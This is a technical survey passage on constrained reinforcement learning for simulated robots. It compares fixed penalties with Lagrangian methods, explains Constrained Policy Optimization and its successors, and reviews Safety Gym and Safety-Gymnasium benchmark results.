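Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that having to search for a penalty weight is a reason to avoid fixed penalties. In their main test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A Lagrangian method also requires tuning, in this case of the multiplier's step size, but 15 of the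 same 20 values worked. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, so the test shows how hard it is to find one, not whether one exists. The test also used supervised learning, where measuring the constraint is much easier than estimating the future cost of a robot's policy. In another of their examples, no fixed penalty works, but the plain Lagrangian method also fails unless something damps the multiplier.

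Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability does not depend on any experiment. A company that raises a collision limit from 1 to 2 has visibly relaxed a requirement. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 3.5 also results in about two collisions per delivery for the speed-choosing robot, but it looks like routine tuning. They limit their position to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit preferences better.

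Chen and colleagues tested both sides of that distinction on heating and cooling. A controller had to keep every zone of a building within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy and emitting little carbon. Because the comfort requirement applies at every step, a penalty on deviations from that range can go directly into the reward. They began with a controller that used a model of the building, rather than trial and error, to compute the best settings for the next five minutes. In theory, a penalty then has the same effect as the constraint once its weight exceeds the multiplier, which they call the shadow price.

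On the 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 did as well as the constraint. On 48 new buildings it did 3.9% worse overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A weight of 100,000 matched the constraint everywhere. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs as if comfort mattered much less, the penalty did up to 28% better than the constraint, because keeping comfort perfect sacrificed more than it gained. So a strict limit can do harm if the designer knows what each unit of comfort is worth.

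A very large penalty weight works for a controller that solves each step almost exactly, but a learning agent has to improve by following noisy gradients. *CSPO* warns that large penalties make the gradient estimates noisier and the agent too cautious. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, had to collect data and then move to assigned positions. With a large penalty for failing, they took 106 steps on average, compared with 18 for a Lagrangian penalty and 28 for no penalty. A moderate penalty might have done better, but the comparison did not include one.

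Chen and colleagues also trained controllers with PPO. After three million steps, the average comfort loss per step was 0.021 with the fixed penalty and 0.0016 with the Lagrangian method. The fixed weight was about four times the shadow price, so in theory it was large enough. Chen and colleagues suspect that using a single reward for the whole building hid the effect of a violation in any one zone, and that the multiplier made that effect visible as it rose from 1 to 50 in one run and 61 in the other. But they never trained with a fixed weight of 50, so adjusting the weight may have mattered less than the size it reached. The multiplier was still rising when training ended, because the controller had rarely met its threshold.

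### Safety during training

Neither a fixed penalty nor a limit keeps the agent safe during training. Ray and colleagues raise this as another objection to the penalty, but they acknowledge that the CMDP only defines which policies are feasible and does not provide a way to stay among them while exploring. A Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero initially ignores the constraint, whereas a fixed penalty applies from the first step. In the building experiment, both methods started with the same weight, and after about 50,000 steps their comfort losses were almost equal, at 0.022 and 0.021.

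Unlike a penalty alone, the cost limit gives an algorithm a number to check a new policy's predicted cost against before adopting the policy.

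## Constrained Policy Optimization on simulated robots

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) makes this check at every update. It uses the current policy's experience to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraints. CPO works for any kind of policy, including neural networks.

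### Judging a new policy from old data

A robot's records describe only the policy that produced them. A new policy would choose different actions, and these would take the robot to states that the old policy rarely visited. An exact formula, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, connects the costs of the two policies:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

Here A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, which is how much more future cost an action brings than the old policy π's average. The average E runs over the states that the new policy π′ visits and the actions it takes. Correcting for the actions is easy. If π′ is twice as likely as π to take some action, each record of that action counts double. Correcting for the states is much harder, because small differences in behaviour compound over hundreds of steps.

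CPO avoids the problem by averaging over the old policy's states and correcting only the actions. The resulting approximation, called a surrogate, is good when the two policies are similar. Suppose a robot enters a busy aisle with probability 0.1 and, once inside, hurries with probability 0.1. Hurrying causes ten collisions and nothing else causes any, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. If a new policy doubles both probabilities, the cost rises to 0.4, but the surrogate gives only 0.3. It includes the extra visits at the old rate of hurrying and the extra hurrying at the old rate of visits, but leaves out their combined effect. If both probabilities rise only to 0.11, the true cost is 0.121 and the surrogate gives 0.120, so a policy change one tenth as large produces an error one hundredth as large.

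### A bound on the error

Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most the surrogate prediction plus

2γεD / (1 − γ)².

D measures how much the policy has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. An algorithm can estimate this average from its records, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference in any state. The other quantity, ε, is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

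The bound contains two factors of 1 − γ. One accounts for the error that accumulates over the robot's future. The other accounts for drift, since a robot that behaves a little differently at each step moves further and further from its old path.

An algorithm could require the whole bound to stay below the cost limit d. Every policy would then comply, as long as the first one did and the estimates were exact. Achiam and colleagues derived this update but did not use it, because the steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. They borrowed instead from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained method that John Schulman and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. CPO's update is to

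maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ,

where both expectations use the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are the same. The last line defines the trust region, and without the middle line the problem would be TRPO's. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01. For a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width for a single action, this lets the centre of the curve move by about 14% of a standard deviation per update. For ten joints that all move equally, it allows about 4.5% each.

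### What the guarantee is worth

The limit on KL divergence also limits D, which gives the worst case for a single update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee permits more cost than the robot could incur. A single state beside a hazard is enough to bring ε to 0.1, if the new policy is ten percentage points more likely to choose an action there that causes one extra collision. With the γ of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used, the allowed excess is about 563, and the most a robot could incur is 200.

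To bring the excess down to 1 in the first case, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20,000 times smaller than the value they chose and would make each step about 140 times shorter. (The real requirement would be milder, because ε usually shrinks too as the policies become more alike.)

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also note, in general terms, that for a fixed δ the bound loosens without limit as γ approaches 1. They add that the bound leaves out errors in estimating the advantages and the expected cost. It also applies only to updates for which the constrained problem has a solution. Achiam and colleagues' claim that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training" is therefore true of the version with tiny steps and perfect estimates, but not of the one they ran.

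The bound still explains why the method might work. It shows that the excess shrinks with the trust region, and that errors do not accumulate across updates because each update starts from a new measurement of the current cost. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real robot goes over its limit.

### One update in detail

CPO begins each update by running the current policy for tens of thousands of steps and training its reward and cost critics on the results. It then simplifies the constrained problem. Near the current weights, the predicted reward and cost are almost linear in the change x to the weights. The KL divergence is almost quadratic, because both it and its slope are zero where the two policies coincide. The problem becomes

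maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ,

where g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

This problem has one unknown for every weight in the network, but its dual has only two for a single cost limit. One is the multiplier λ, the price on cost, and the other, η, is a price on moving away from the old policy. Once both are known, the step is

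x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / η.

Achiam and colleagues derived a formula for the two Lagrange multipliers, so with one constraint no search is necessary. Working with H⁻¹ takes the most computation. For the humanoid's roughly 9,000 weights, H has about 81 million entries. CPO never inverts H, and instead approximates the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively with the conjugate gradient method.

To illustrate the update, suppose a policy has only two weights. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), so that only the first weight affects the cost, and let the trust region be a circle of radius 1.

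| Current cost | Step | Change in reward | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (0.6, 0.8) | +5.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 below | (0.2, 0.98) | +4.5 | 2.2 |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | +4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.5, 0.87) | +2.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 above | (−1, 0) | −3.0 | no solution |

When cost is well below the limit, the constraint doesn't affect the update, and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. Closer to the limit, the step changes direction to keep cost within it. Above the limit, the step brings cost back down while gaining as much reward as it can. In the last row, cost needs to fall by 1.2, but no step inside the trust region can reduce it that much. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of reward. Here that lowers cost by 1.

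CPO calculates the multiplier in the table afresh at each update, so it depends only on the current situation. A Lagrangian method stores its multiplier and adjusts it gradually. If that multiplier started at 0 and grew by 0.01 times the excess at each update, it would take about a thousand updates to reach 5.3 at a constant excess of 0.5.

The linear and quadratic approximations can be inaccurate, so CPO checks the proposed step x with a line search. It tries the full step, then progressively shorter ones, until one satisfies the original surrogate constraint and the KL limit. The search uses only data already collected, so the robot's true cost under the new policy remains unknown until the next batch of experience.

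Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin that they called cost shaping. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the ant and the humanoid), and added this probability to the cost. A robot heading for the boundary therefore incurs a cost before it gets there. The shaped cost is never lower than the true one, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. Shaping also gives the algorithm a smoother signal than a cost that jumps from 0 to 1.

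### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots. The simplest was a point that moves on a plane, with 9 numbers in its state and 2 in its action. The others were a four-legged "ant", with 32 numbers in its state and 8 in its action, and the humanoid described earlier. The policy network for each robot had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units.

In the Circle task, a robot earned reward for running fast along a wide circle, but each step outside a narrow central strip incurred a cost of 1. The ant's circle had a radius of 10, and its strip extended 3 to either side of the centre, so the best permitted path ran partly along straight lines. There were no walls, so the robot could learn where the strip ended only from the cost. In the Gather task, a robot earned 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limit was 0.1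 for the point robot, which allowed about one bomb in every ten episodes, and 0.2 for the ant. The humanoid ran only the Circle task, so there were five combinations of robot and task.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its algorithm, CPO, with a Lagrangian method and with unconstrained TRPO, using 5 random seeds for the point robot and 10 for the others. The Lagrangian method used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the main difference was how each set the multiplier. TRPO broke the constraint limits, which confirmed that robots pursuing only reward would not stay within them by chance.

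CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five tests, and almost exactly at the limit with the point robot. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected along the way. In the ant's Circle task, it kept the cost roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point robot's tasks, but it could greatly reduce the reward.

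CPO met the constraint without giving up reward. It also outperformed a method with the same trust region, which suggests that the improvement came from solving for the multiplier anew at each update. But most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which the algorithm constrained, rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO met the limit almost completely when trained with shaping and came close when trained without it.

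Keeping costs within the limit also required some tuning. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the estimate of the cost advantage relies on recorded future costs rather than the cost critic's predictions. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to set it below 1, and they chose 0.5 after a small search. At 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. In the example with two weights, if the estimate of b were twice its true size, a robot 0.5 above the limit would appear to need a correction of only 0.25, and would remain 0.25 above. Researchers can find such a setting in a simulator by trying several, but on a real robot each failed attempt could cause damage.

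They also tested fixed penalties on the ant in the Circle task, training it with TRPO on a reward that included the penalty. With a penalty of 1 per unit of shaped cost, the ant pursued reward and accumulated a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward. CPO balanced reward and cost without needing a manually chosen penalty.

This does not show that every fixed penalty would fail. The only other value tested was 50, and a penalty of 2 or 3 might have worked. The result at 5 probably has to do with timing. An ant that has not yet learned to run earns little reward, so a high penalty favors staying still. CPO does not penalize cost while the ant is well below the limit, so the ant can learn to run before the constraint takes effect.

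### Keeping the trust region inside the limit

Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the later Safety Gym tasks revealed CPO's limits and prompted a switch to a different method. Other researchers tried to fix CPO's update.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit: its estimates of the cost advantage are noisy, and the constraint has no influence until the policy is close to the boundary. The paper's method, C-TRPO, changes how distance is measured in the trust region. It adds a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit, such as one based on the negative logarithm of the remaining margin. This makes steps towards the limit "longer", so the algorithm starts moving parallel to the boundary sooner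 than CPO would. C-TRPO would never exceed the limit if it started from a safe policy and knew the costs exactly, but it can when costs are estimated, so it also has a recovery step.

*CSPO* compares both methods with its own on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. CSPO is a Lagrangian method with a correction added only while the policy is over the cost limit. The table gives average costs over five seeds near the end of training, and the limit is 25.

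| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| Point robot, Goal | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| Car, Goal | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Point robot, Button | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| Car, Button | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |

CPO stayed within the cost limit on the humanoid, the most complex body in the table, but exceeded it on a car with two wheels to control, so the number of joints does not explain its failures. The results mostly follow the type of cost. The ant, the humanoid and the one-legged hopper incur cost for moving too fast, which a robot can measure from its own motion. The point robot and the car incur cost for entering unsafe areas, which they have to detect at a distance, and contact with a hazard is abrupt. CPO also failed on the hopper, however, even though the hopper's cost depends on speed.

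C-TRPO reshapes the trust region, but it still exceeded the limit in three out of four cases on the navigation tasks. It was also more cautious than CPO on the humanoid, with a return of about 5,450 compared with 6,210. CSPO stayed within the limit on every task, although one of its parameters was set separately for the walking robots and the navigation tasks.

### Updates that have no solution

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the case in the last row of the two-weight example, where the trust region and the feasible region do not overlap. This can happen after a bad step, or at the start if the initial policy is unsafe. They replace the constraint in each update with a penalty on the predicted excess, instead of switching to a recovery step. This is the kinked penalty discussed earlier, so a large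 enough weight gives the same solution as the constraint whenever one exists, and the penalised problem still has a solution when the constrained problem has none.

In the example, a robot 1.2 above the limit with a penalty weight of 10 would take the step (−0.87, 0.5). The cost would fall by 0.87, compared with 1 for CPO's recovery step, but the robot would lose only 0.6 of its reward instead of 3. Sun and colleagues prove that the violation never increases between updates in an idealised version with exact estimates and a large enough weight. Like Achiam and colleagues, they then found that the idealised version could take very small steps, and replaced it with a trust region.

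### KFCPO

In *KFCPO*, Lim and Yoo (2025) attribute part of CPO's overshoot to the conjugate gradient method, which stops after a limited number of iterations and so gives only rough values for H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. They replace it with K-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of H using two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, this part of H has almost 17 million entries, whereas the two matrices have 4,096 each and are small enough to invert directly.

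KFCPO also drops the constrained problem that CPO solves at each update. Instead, it computes one direction that raises reward and another that lowers cost, and blends them. The weight on cost follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero when the average cost is low, reaches one half at a chosen point below the limit, and is close to one above the limit. Priority therefore shifts gradually from reward to cost, starting before the limit is exceeded. If the two directions conflict, KFCPO removes the part of the cost direction that would reduce reward before blending them.

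When the two directions are nearly opposite, this leaves little of the cost direction. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that the final step can still raise the cost in such cases, and they rely on the small weight on reward to limit the increase. KFCPO no longer enforces the surrogate constraint, so CPO's worst-case bound does not apply to it. As a last safeguard, KFCPO checks the KL divergence after each small batch of data and undoes the change if the policy has moved too far.

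Lim and Yoo trained the point robot and the car on the Goal and Button tasks for one million steps, with three seeds. In the Goal tasks, a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards. In the Button tasks, it must press the right button while also avoiding moving obstacles. On the point robot's Goal task, CPO earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost limit, with an average cost of 28.05. KFCPO stayed within the limit at 21.46, and its reward was 50.2% higher than that of the best other compliant method. On the car's Goal task, KFCPO's reward was 10.3% higher by the same comparison, and its cost was 16.07. On both Button tasks, only KFCPO stayed within the limit.

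The improvement of 10.3% to 50.2% that Lim and Yoo report "across environments" in their abstract can refer only to the two Goal tasks, because no rival method complied with the constraints on the Button tasks. They also excluded P3O, a compliant method, from the comparison because its learning was unstable.

All the methods, including KFCPO, earned little reward on the Button tasks, so KFCPO stayed within the limit there partly because the robot had not learned the task. Lim and Yoo suggest that the networks were too small, with hidden layers of 64 units for up to 88 inputs. The training may also have been too short, since Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for ten times as many steps. In the *CSPO* comparison, several of the older methods did stay within the limit on the point robot's Button task.

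Lim and Yoo introduced their changes together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the better matrix approximation. The earlier, gradual shift towards reducing cost might explain most of it. They also did not test the ant or the humanoid, where a better approximation of H would matter more, and they say hardware limits kept them from trying deeper networks.

### SafeMPO

CPO tries to return to the feasible region in one update whenever its trust region allows. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) aims only to make each policy somewhat safer than the last. It first solves for improved behaviour without a network, so that a network's limits do not restrict the solution. This solution is guaranteed to lie closer to the feasible set. SafeMPO then trains the policy network to imitate this solution.

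Mattick and colleagues argue that this makes learning more stable early in training, when the policy has little information about where the boundaries are. CPO is weakest at this stage because an exact correction based on a poor estimate of the cost gradient can be wrong. They prove that such incremental methods converge to the safe set and report that even the simplest version matches or outperforms highly tuned rivals on difficult constrained tasks.

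Achiam and colleagues wanted to guarantee safety after every update, which convergence does not do. If each update halved the excess, a robot with a cost of 65 and a limit of 25 would go to 45, then 35, then 30, and would still be unsafe after all three updates. The imitation stage can also add errors, for example if the improved distribution of actions has two peaks and the network can output only a bell curve. SafeMPO is therefore better suited to a simulator, where the robot needs to be safe only by the end of training, than to a machine that has to be safe from the first day.

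*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks with a cost limit of zero. It requires each policy update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows.

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

Tangri and Calliess kept CPO's trust region and recovery step but changed the constraint. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. CPO could limit the same probability if it were given an extra cost of 1 for every episode over the threshold and a limit on the average of that cost. But if only 2% of episodes are over, the extra cost is 0 in the other 98%, so those episodes give no sign of the problem.

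Canary uses the mean and variance of the total cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality turns these into an upper limit on the chance of a bad episode, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. For example, if the total cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the chance of reaching 45 is at most 25 / (25 + 35²), or 2%. Tangri and Calliess extended CPO's worst-case bound to this constraint, but the extended bound has the same weakness when γ is close to 1.

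A comparison of CPO and Canary allowed a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold and used 30 seeds on each of three tasks. With a cost of 1 per bad episode, CPO's rate of exceeding the threshold settled at 3.0% for an ant with a limited battery, 6.0% for a point robot among hazards and 4.1% on a small grid of ice. Canary's rate settled at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but its reward was lower, at 81 against CPO's 203 with the ant and 4.0 against 12.1 with the point robot.

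In those two robot tasks, every run of Canary ended up violating the stricter constraint it was meant to enforce. Most runs still kept the chance of a bad episode below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and the robots' actual costs were less extreme.

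## The Safety Gym benchmark

By 2019 there were several methods for constrained reinforcement learning, but papers tested them on different tasks and scored them differently, so it was hard to tell which worked best. That November, Ray and two colleagues, including Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots and obstacle courses, as a common test. CPO did badly on it. The Lagrangian approach, which CPO had beaten in 2017, kept costs near the limit but earned much less reward.

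### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym comes with three robots. Point moves on a flat floor, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, which it has to coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve controls, two at each hip and one at each knee. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo's body so that random movements would usually leave it standing and carry it some distance, which means it does not have to learn to balance before it can learn anything else.

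The robot's tasks are Goal (reach a target), Button (press the right button) and Push (move a box into a marked circle). After each success a new target appears, and the episode continues until step 1,000. The robot earns small rewards for progress towards the target and a large one for reaching it.

The courses contain five kinds of hazard: danger areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. A robot can drive through a danger area, whereas a pillar blocks it and a gremlin may come towards it. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind, but Ray and colleagues combined them into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step, so touching a vase counts as much as hitting a gremlin.

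Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some hazards, and level 2 has many. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 make up the constrained benchmark.

Safety Gym generates a new layout for every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. It has to find the hazards with simulated lidar, a coarse sensor that detects nearby objects of one kind in each direction. In the Circle task of 2017, by contrast, the safe strip was always in the same place.

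### Measuring safety during training

Ray and colleagues judge a training run by the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole run. The cost rate includes unsafe steps even in episodes that stayed within the cost limit. They argue that the same amount of cost usually means the same amount of risk, whether or not an episode went over the limit.

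Because the cost rate is an average, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but in a long run, later safe episodes can bring the rate below the limit despite many unsafe steps early on. Suppose a robot is unsafe on 200 steps of each of its first 1,000 episodes and on 10 steps of each episode after that. After 2,000 episodes its cost rate is 0.105, about four times the permitted 0.025. After 20,000 episodes it is 0.0195, which is below the limit.

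The cost rate also misses swings between safe and unsafe policies. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. If a run spends half its time at a cost of 50 and half at 0, its cost rate is 0.025, the same as for a run that stays at 25. The average overshoot is 0.5 for the first run and 0 for the second. But a run with no accidents would also score 0, so this measure can't replace the cost rate.

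To combine results from 18 environments, Ray and colleagues divided each algorithm's score by that of PPO trained without constraints. For violations, they compared only the excess over the limit. If the limit is 25, PPO's average cost is 125 and another algorithm's is 45, their excesses are 100 and 20, so the other algorithm's normalised violation is 0.2. Any cost below the limit counts as zero excess, so a very safe result in one environment cannot cancel an unsafe one in another.

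### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

The benchmark compared unconstrained PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. At each update, a Lagrangian version

1. runs the current policy for 30 episodes (60 for Doggo) and averages their costs;
2. raises the multiplier λ if the average is above 25 and lowers it if the average is below, in proportion to the difference, but never takes it below zero;
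3. uses the critics to estimate the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A_C of each recorded action;
4. improves the policy with A − λA_C in place of the usual advantage.

The two versions differ in how they keep the new policy close to the old one. TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO's trust region. PPO-Lagrangian takes many small gradient steps on the same batch of data, and its objective gives no further gain for changing an action's probability beyond a set proportion, such as 20%. Ray and colleagues' version also ends these steps early if the policy has moved too far.

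TRPO-Lagrangian is much like the Lagrangian method of 2017, which also shared CPO's trust region and differed mainly in how it set the multiplier.

Each policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Point and Car agents trained for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, with about 333 adjustments to the multiplier. Doggo agents trained for 100 million steps, with about 1,670. Ray and colleagues used three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment.

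### Safe robots and walking robots

In this table of their results, the first number in each cell is the normalised return and the second is the normalised violation.

| Algorithm | All 18 environments | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 / 1.132 | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |
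| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost but lost most of its reward. The loss was greater on more crowded courses, with TRPO-Lagrangian's return falling from 0.509 at level 1 to 0.153 at level 2. Some loss is unavoidable because PPO earned part of its reward by cutting through hazards, but the benchmark does not include the best return that a compliant robot could earn.

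No algorithm could make Doggo walk to its targets and avoid the hazards on the way, although neither the body nor the hazards were too difficult separately. PPO learned to make Doggo walk to its targets, and with Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more than half of PPO's return while nearly keeping to the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo's cost close to the limit but earned a return of zero, like the warehouse robot that never leaves its corner. Doggo may still have moved, since a robot that wanders aimlessly moves away from its target about as often as towards it and so also earns roughly nothing.

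CPO did get Doggo walking and earned 55% of PPO's return, but it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. The constraint still had some effect, since TRPO, on which CPO is based, exceeded the limit by about 1.5 times as much as PPO.

The Lagrangian methods may have failed because of timing, and the same may be true of the 2017 ant trained with a fixed penalty of 5. If the multiplier rises before Doggo can walk properly, Doggo does best by moving as little as possible.

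If so, teaching the robot its task first and imposing the limit afterwards should help. Tomilin and colleagues tried this on four of their hardest tasks, spending half of the training steps on each stage. It helped a two-legged walker that had to step between danger zones and was too cautious when it trained under the limit from the start. It did not help a humanoid that had to crouch under a low ceiling, or a point robot among hazards. With a robot arm, all but one of the constrained methods then broke the limit. On a real robot, the first stage would also mean training with no protection.

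### Why CPO fell behind

CPO stayed close to the cost limit in its 2017 experiments but exceeded it in almost every Safety Gym environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks previously used to test CPO. That seems plausible, since predicting the cost of a new policy must be harder when the hazards change position every episode.

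*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also left out cost shaping, which adds to the cost a learned prediction that the robot is about to become unsafe. This omission probably doesn't fully explain why CPO exceeded the cost limit in Safety Gym, because CPO had come close to the limit without shaping in 2017.

The Lagrangian methods also faced approximation errors, but the way they set the multiplier probably protected them. If every new policy had a cost 10 higher than predicted, CPO would target a cost of 25 and end up at 35. Even after measuring that 35 in the next batch of experience, it would target 25 and end up at 35 again. TRPO-Lagrangian would keep raising its multiplier for as long as the measured cost was above 25, even if its predictions never improved.

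Later results fit this explanation. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained CPO on new versions of the Goal task with up to 8,000 simulated robots at once, using eight seeds. In the largest runs, with costs estimated directly from the robots' experience, CPO exceeded the cost limit, averaging 27.0 for Point and 26.5 for Car. They then made CPO aim below the limit by a fairly small margin, based mainly on the statistical uncertainty of the cost estimate. This corrected the overshoot on both robots. Average costs fell to 21.2 and 21.1, while rewards fell by 11% and 8%.

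The quality of the code also matters. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, compares its own version of CPO with the 2019 code. On Point's Goal task at level 1, the average cost was 1.10 times the limit with the new version and 1.99 times with the old one, for almost the same reward. On Car's Goal task, the figures were 1.63 and 2.49, but the new version's reward was also lower. The new version still exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in this comparison.

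CPO looks better when the constraint is a speed limit. Ji and colleagues found final average costs of 14.1 for the ant and 5.7 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. *SteinGate* (2026) reports large cost swings and frequent violations for CPO on both. Both findings can be true because a policy's cost may swing widely during training and still end under the limit.

### Tuning and chance

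Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the scores did not represent the best any of them could do. Tomilin and colleagues later measured how much tuning can matter. In a task where a point robot pushes a block to a goal, they lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit on changes in action probabilities from 30% to 10%. Its reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its average cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9. Adjusting this one setting, which is unrelated to safety, lifted PPO-Lagrangian's reward above that of FOCOPS, a trust-region method whose reward had been about twice as high before the change.

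PPO-Lagrangian's cost also stayed close to the limit in most of the other settings, while its reward varied widely. The low constraint violations reported for the Lagrangian methods in 2019 are therefore more trustworthy than their low returns, which better tuning might have raised.

Three seeds are also few. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended an average of 40% to either side of the mean score, compared with 22% for five seeds. Sometimes three runs happened to agree and gave a narrow interval that later runs contradicted. Averaging over 18 environments makes the 2019 totals steadier than the result from any single environment. The small difference in return between the two Lagrangian methods could still be due to chance, but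 the difference between CPO's violation of 0.593 and the Lagrangian methods' violations of about 0.02 is much too large to be.

### Doggo after 2019

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reported the first improvement within a year, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They changed how the multiplier responds to cost and trained Doggo on the Goal and Button tasks, reporting high rewards at relatively low cost and a new state of the art. But they set Doggo's cost limit at 50 for Goal and between 50 and 200 for Button, which allowed it to be unsafe two to eight times as often as in the original benchmark. Their policy network also had a memory, which the 2019 networks lacked.

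In 2023, Ji and colleagues returned to a limit of 25 with Safety-Gymnasium, which keeps Point, Car and Doggo and adds a racing car, the ant and several tasks with speed limits. The table compares the best return that any constrained method achieved within the limit with the return of unconstrained PPO.

| Robot and task | PPO's cost | Best compliant return, as a share of PPO's | Cost of that method |
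|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | 48.2 | 72% | 22.9 |
| Ant, Goal level 1 | 45.3 | 29% | 19.6 |
| Doggo, Goal level 1 | 57.1 | 30% | 12.4 |
| Doggo, Goal level 2 | 123.3 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| Doggo, Circle level 1 | 828.5 | 77% | 11.5 |
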